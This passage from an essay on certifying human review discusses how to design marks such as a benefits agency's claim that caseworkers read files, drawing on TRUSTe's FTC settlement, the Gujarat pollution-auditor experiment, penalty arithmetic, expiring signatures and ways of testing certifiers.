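Abolishing every mark would do harm too. Outsiders couldn't tell an agency that pays its caseworkers to read files from one that doesn't, and a company that sells careful human review can't easily charge more for it if buyers can't tell it from careless review. A good certificate would let the careful company earn back its costs. Edelman cites research on comparison-shopping sites in which merchants with seals charged higher prices without losing customers, though this is encouraging only if careless merchants can't get the seal.

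A specific promise also gives a regulator something to enforce. The FTC could call TRUSTe's missed reviews deceptive because TRUSTe had told the public that it did them every year. If it had promised only to "promote trust", the case would have been much harder. The Authors Guild doesn't check manuscripts for its *Human Authored Certification*, but an author who lies to get the mark breaks a signed agreement, which a downloaded icon doesn't require. As with the robo-signed affidavits, the agreement deters lying only if somebody is likely to find out.

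The best evidence that certification can work comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories must hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues published an experiment on 473 of these factories. Under the usual arrangement, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Those auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

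For about half of the factories, the researchers changed the arrangement by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and sending other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors partly for accuracy. The auditors became 80% less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The researchers made all these changes together, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Pollution also has a true value that a second person can measure, unlike the caseworker's judgment in case 4471. An auditor could still repeat a test with planted errors, though.

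### Designing a mark that can fail

For the benefits agency, the obvious lesson is to have somebody else choose and pay the auditor. A regulator could charge every agency a levy and assign auditors at random, and the auditors should pick the files. If nobody reviewed 5% of the cases, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

If the agency picks the 60 files the auditor checks, the chance that they include an unreviewed case may be zero. The auditor also has to recognise an unreviewed case, and she can't do that from a signed receipt alone.

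Penalties have to allow for the cases that auditors miss. Suppose skipping a review saves the agency £5, an auditor examines one case in a hundred, and she recognises half of the skipped reviews. The penalty for each must then exceed

£5 / (0.01 × 0.5) = £1,000

TRUSTe paid less than $200 for each missed review. Advocacy groups called this "far too low to deter future violations", according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*. The FTC replied that it was a significant portion of what TRUSTe had earned from the reviews it skipped. But a certifier that risks only its earnings from skipped reviews could still expect to profit if it thinks regulators will miss most of them. The law firm Hunton reports that the order also requires annual sworn statements to the FTC. These make a repeat violation riskier. The agency should normally bear the penalty for false claims of human review,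 because penalizing the caseworker deepens the crumple zone and leaves her targets unchanged.

A mark should also expire unless somebody renews it. TRUSTe's annual review was supposed to ensure this, but the seals stayed up when the reviews didn't happen. For a digital mark, the certifier can issue a signature that is valid for twelve months, after which software rejects it automatically. Expiry is harder to enforce in print. Books By People gives each title an ID and a QR code so that readers can look up its current status, but a stamp on a printed cover remains even if the scheme withdraws certification.

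Narrow wording takes little effort and is worth having. An auditor can test the claim "An officer opened the medical evidence in this case and approved the refusal", unlike "human-centred decision-making". Narrow wording won't do much for readers who don't look closely, as most people in the Chrome experiment apparently didn't. It can also be so narrow that it becomes a disclaimer. TRUSTe's terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications, which left little reason to display them.

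Certifiers could publish their failure rates, though a raw figure is as ambiguous as a caseworker's override rate. TRUSTe's 12% might mean strict examiners or poor applicants. Testing the certifier would be more informative. Someone could send Librinova and Books By People 50 AI-written novels with invented drafts, and publish how many got the label. A regulator could likewise ask whoever certifies the benefits agency to assess a fictional office where nobody reads the files. If that office passed, the agency's own certificate would be poor evidence that anyone there reads them.

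Affected people also need a way to contest the record, and the certifier shouldn't judge those disputes. Edelman notes that when violations at certified sites came to light, the proof came from outside complaints, not TRUSTe. Edelman suggests regulators collect and publish complaints, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines, and that certifiers be liable for negligence.

A simpler option for the claimant in case 4471 would be a refusal letter that gives the record's number and a deadline for disputing it before an independent reviewer. Her payment would continue in the meantime. If the agency couldn't show by that deadline that a person had considered her doctor's letter, the refusal would lapse and a caseworker would have to start again.
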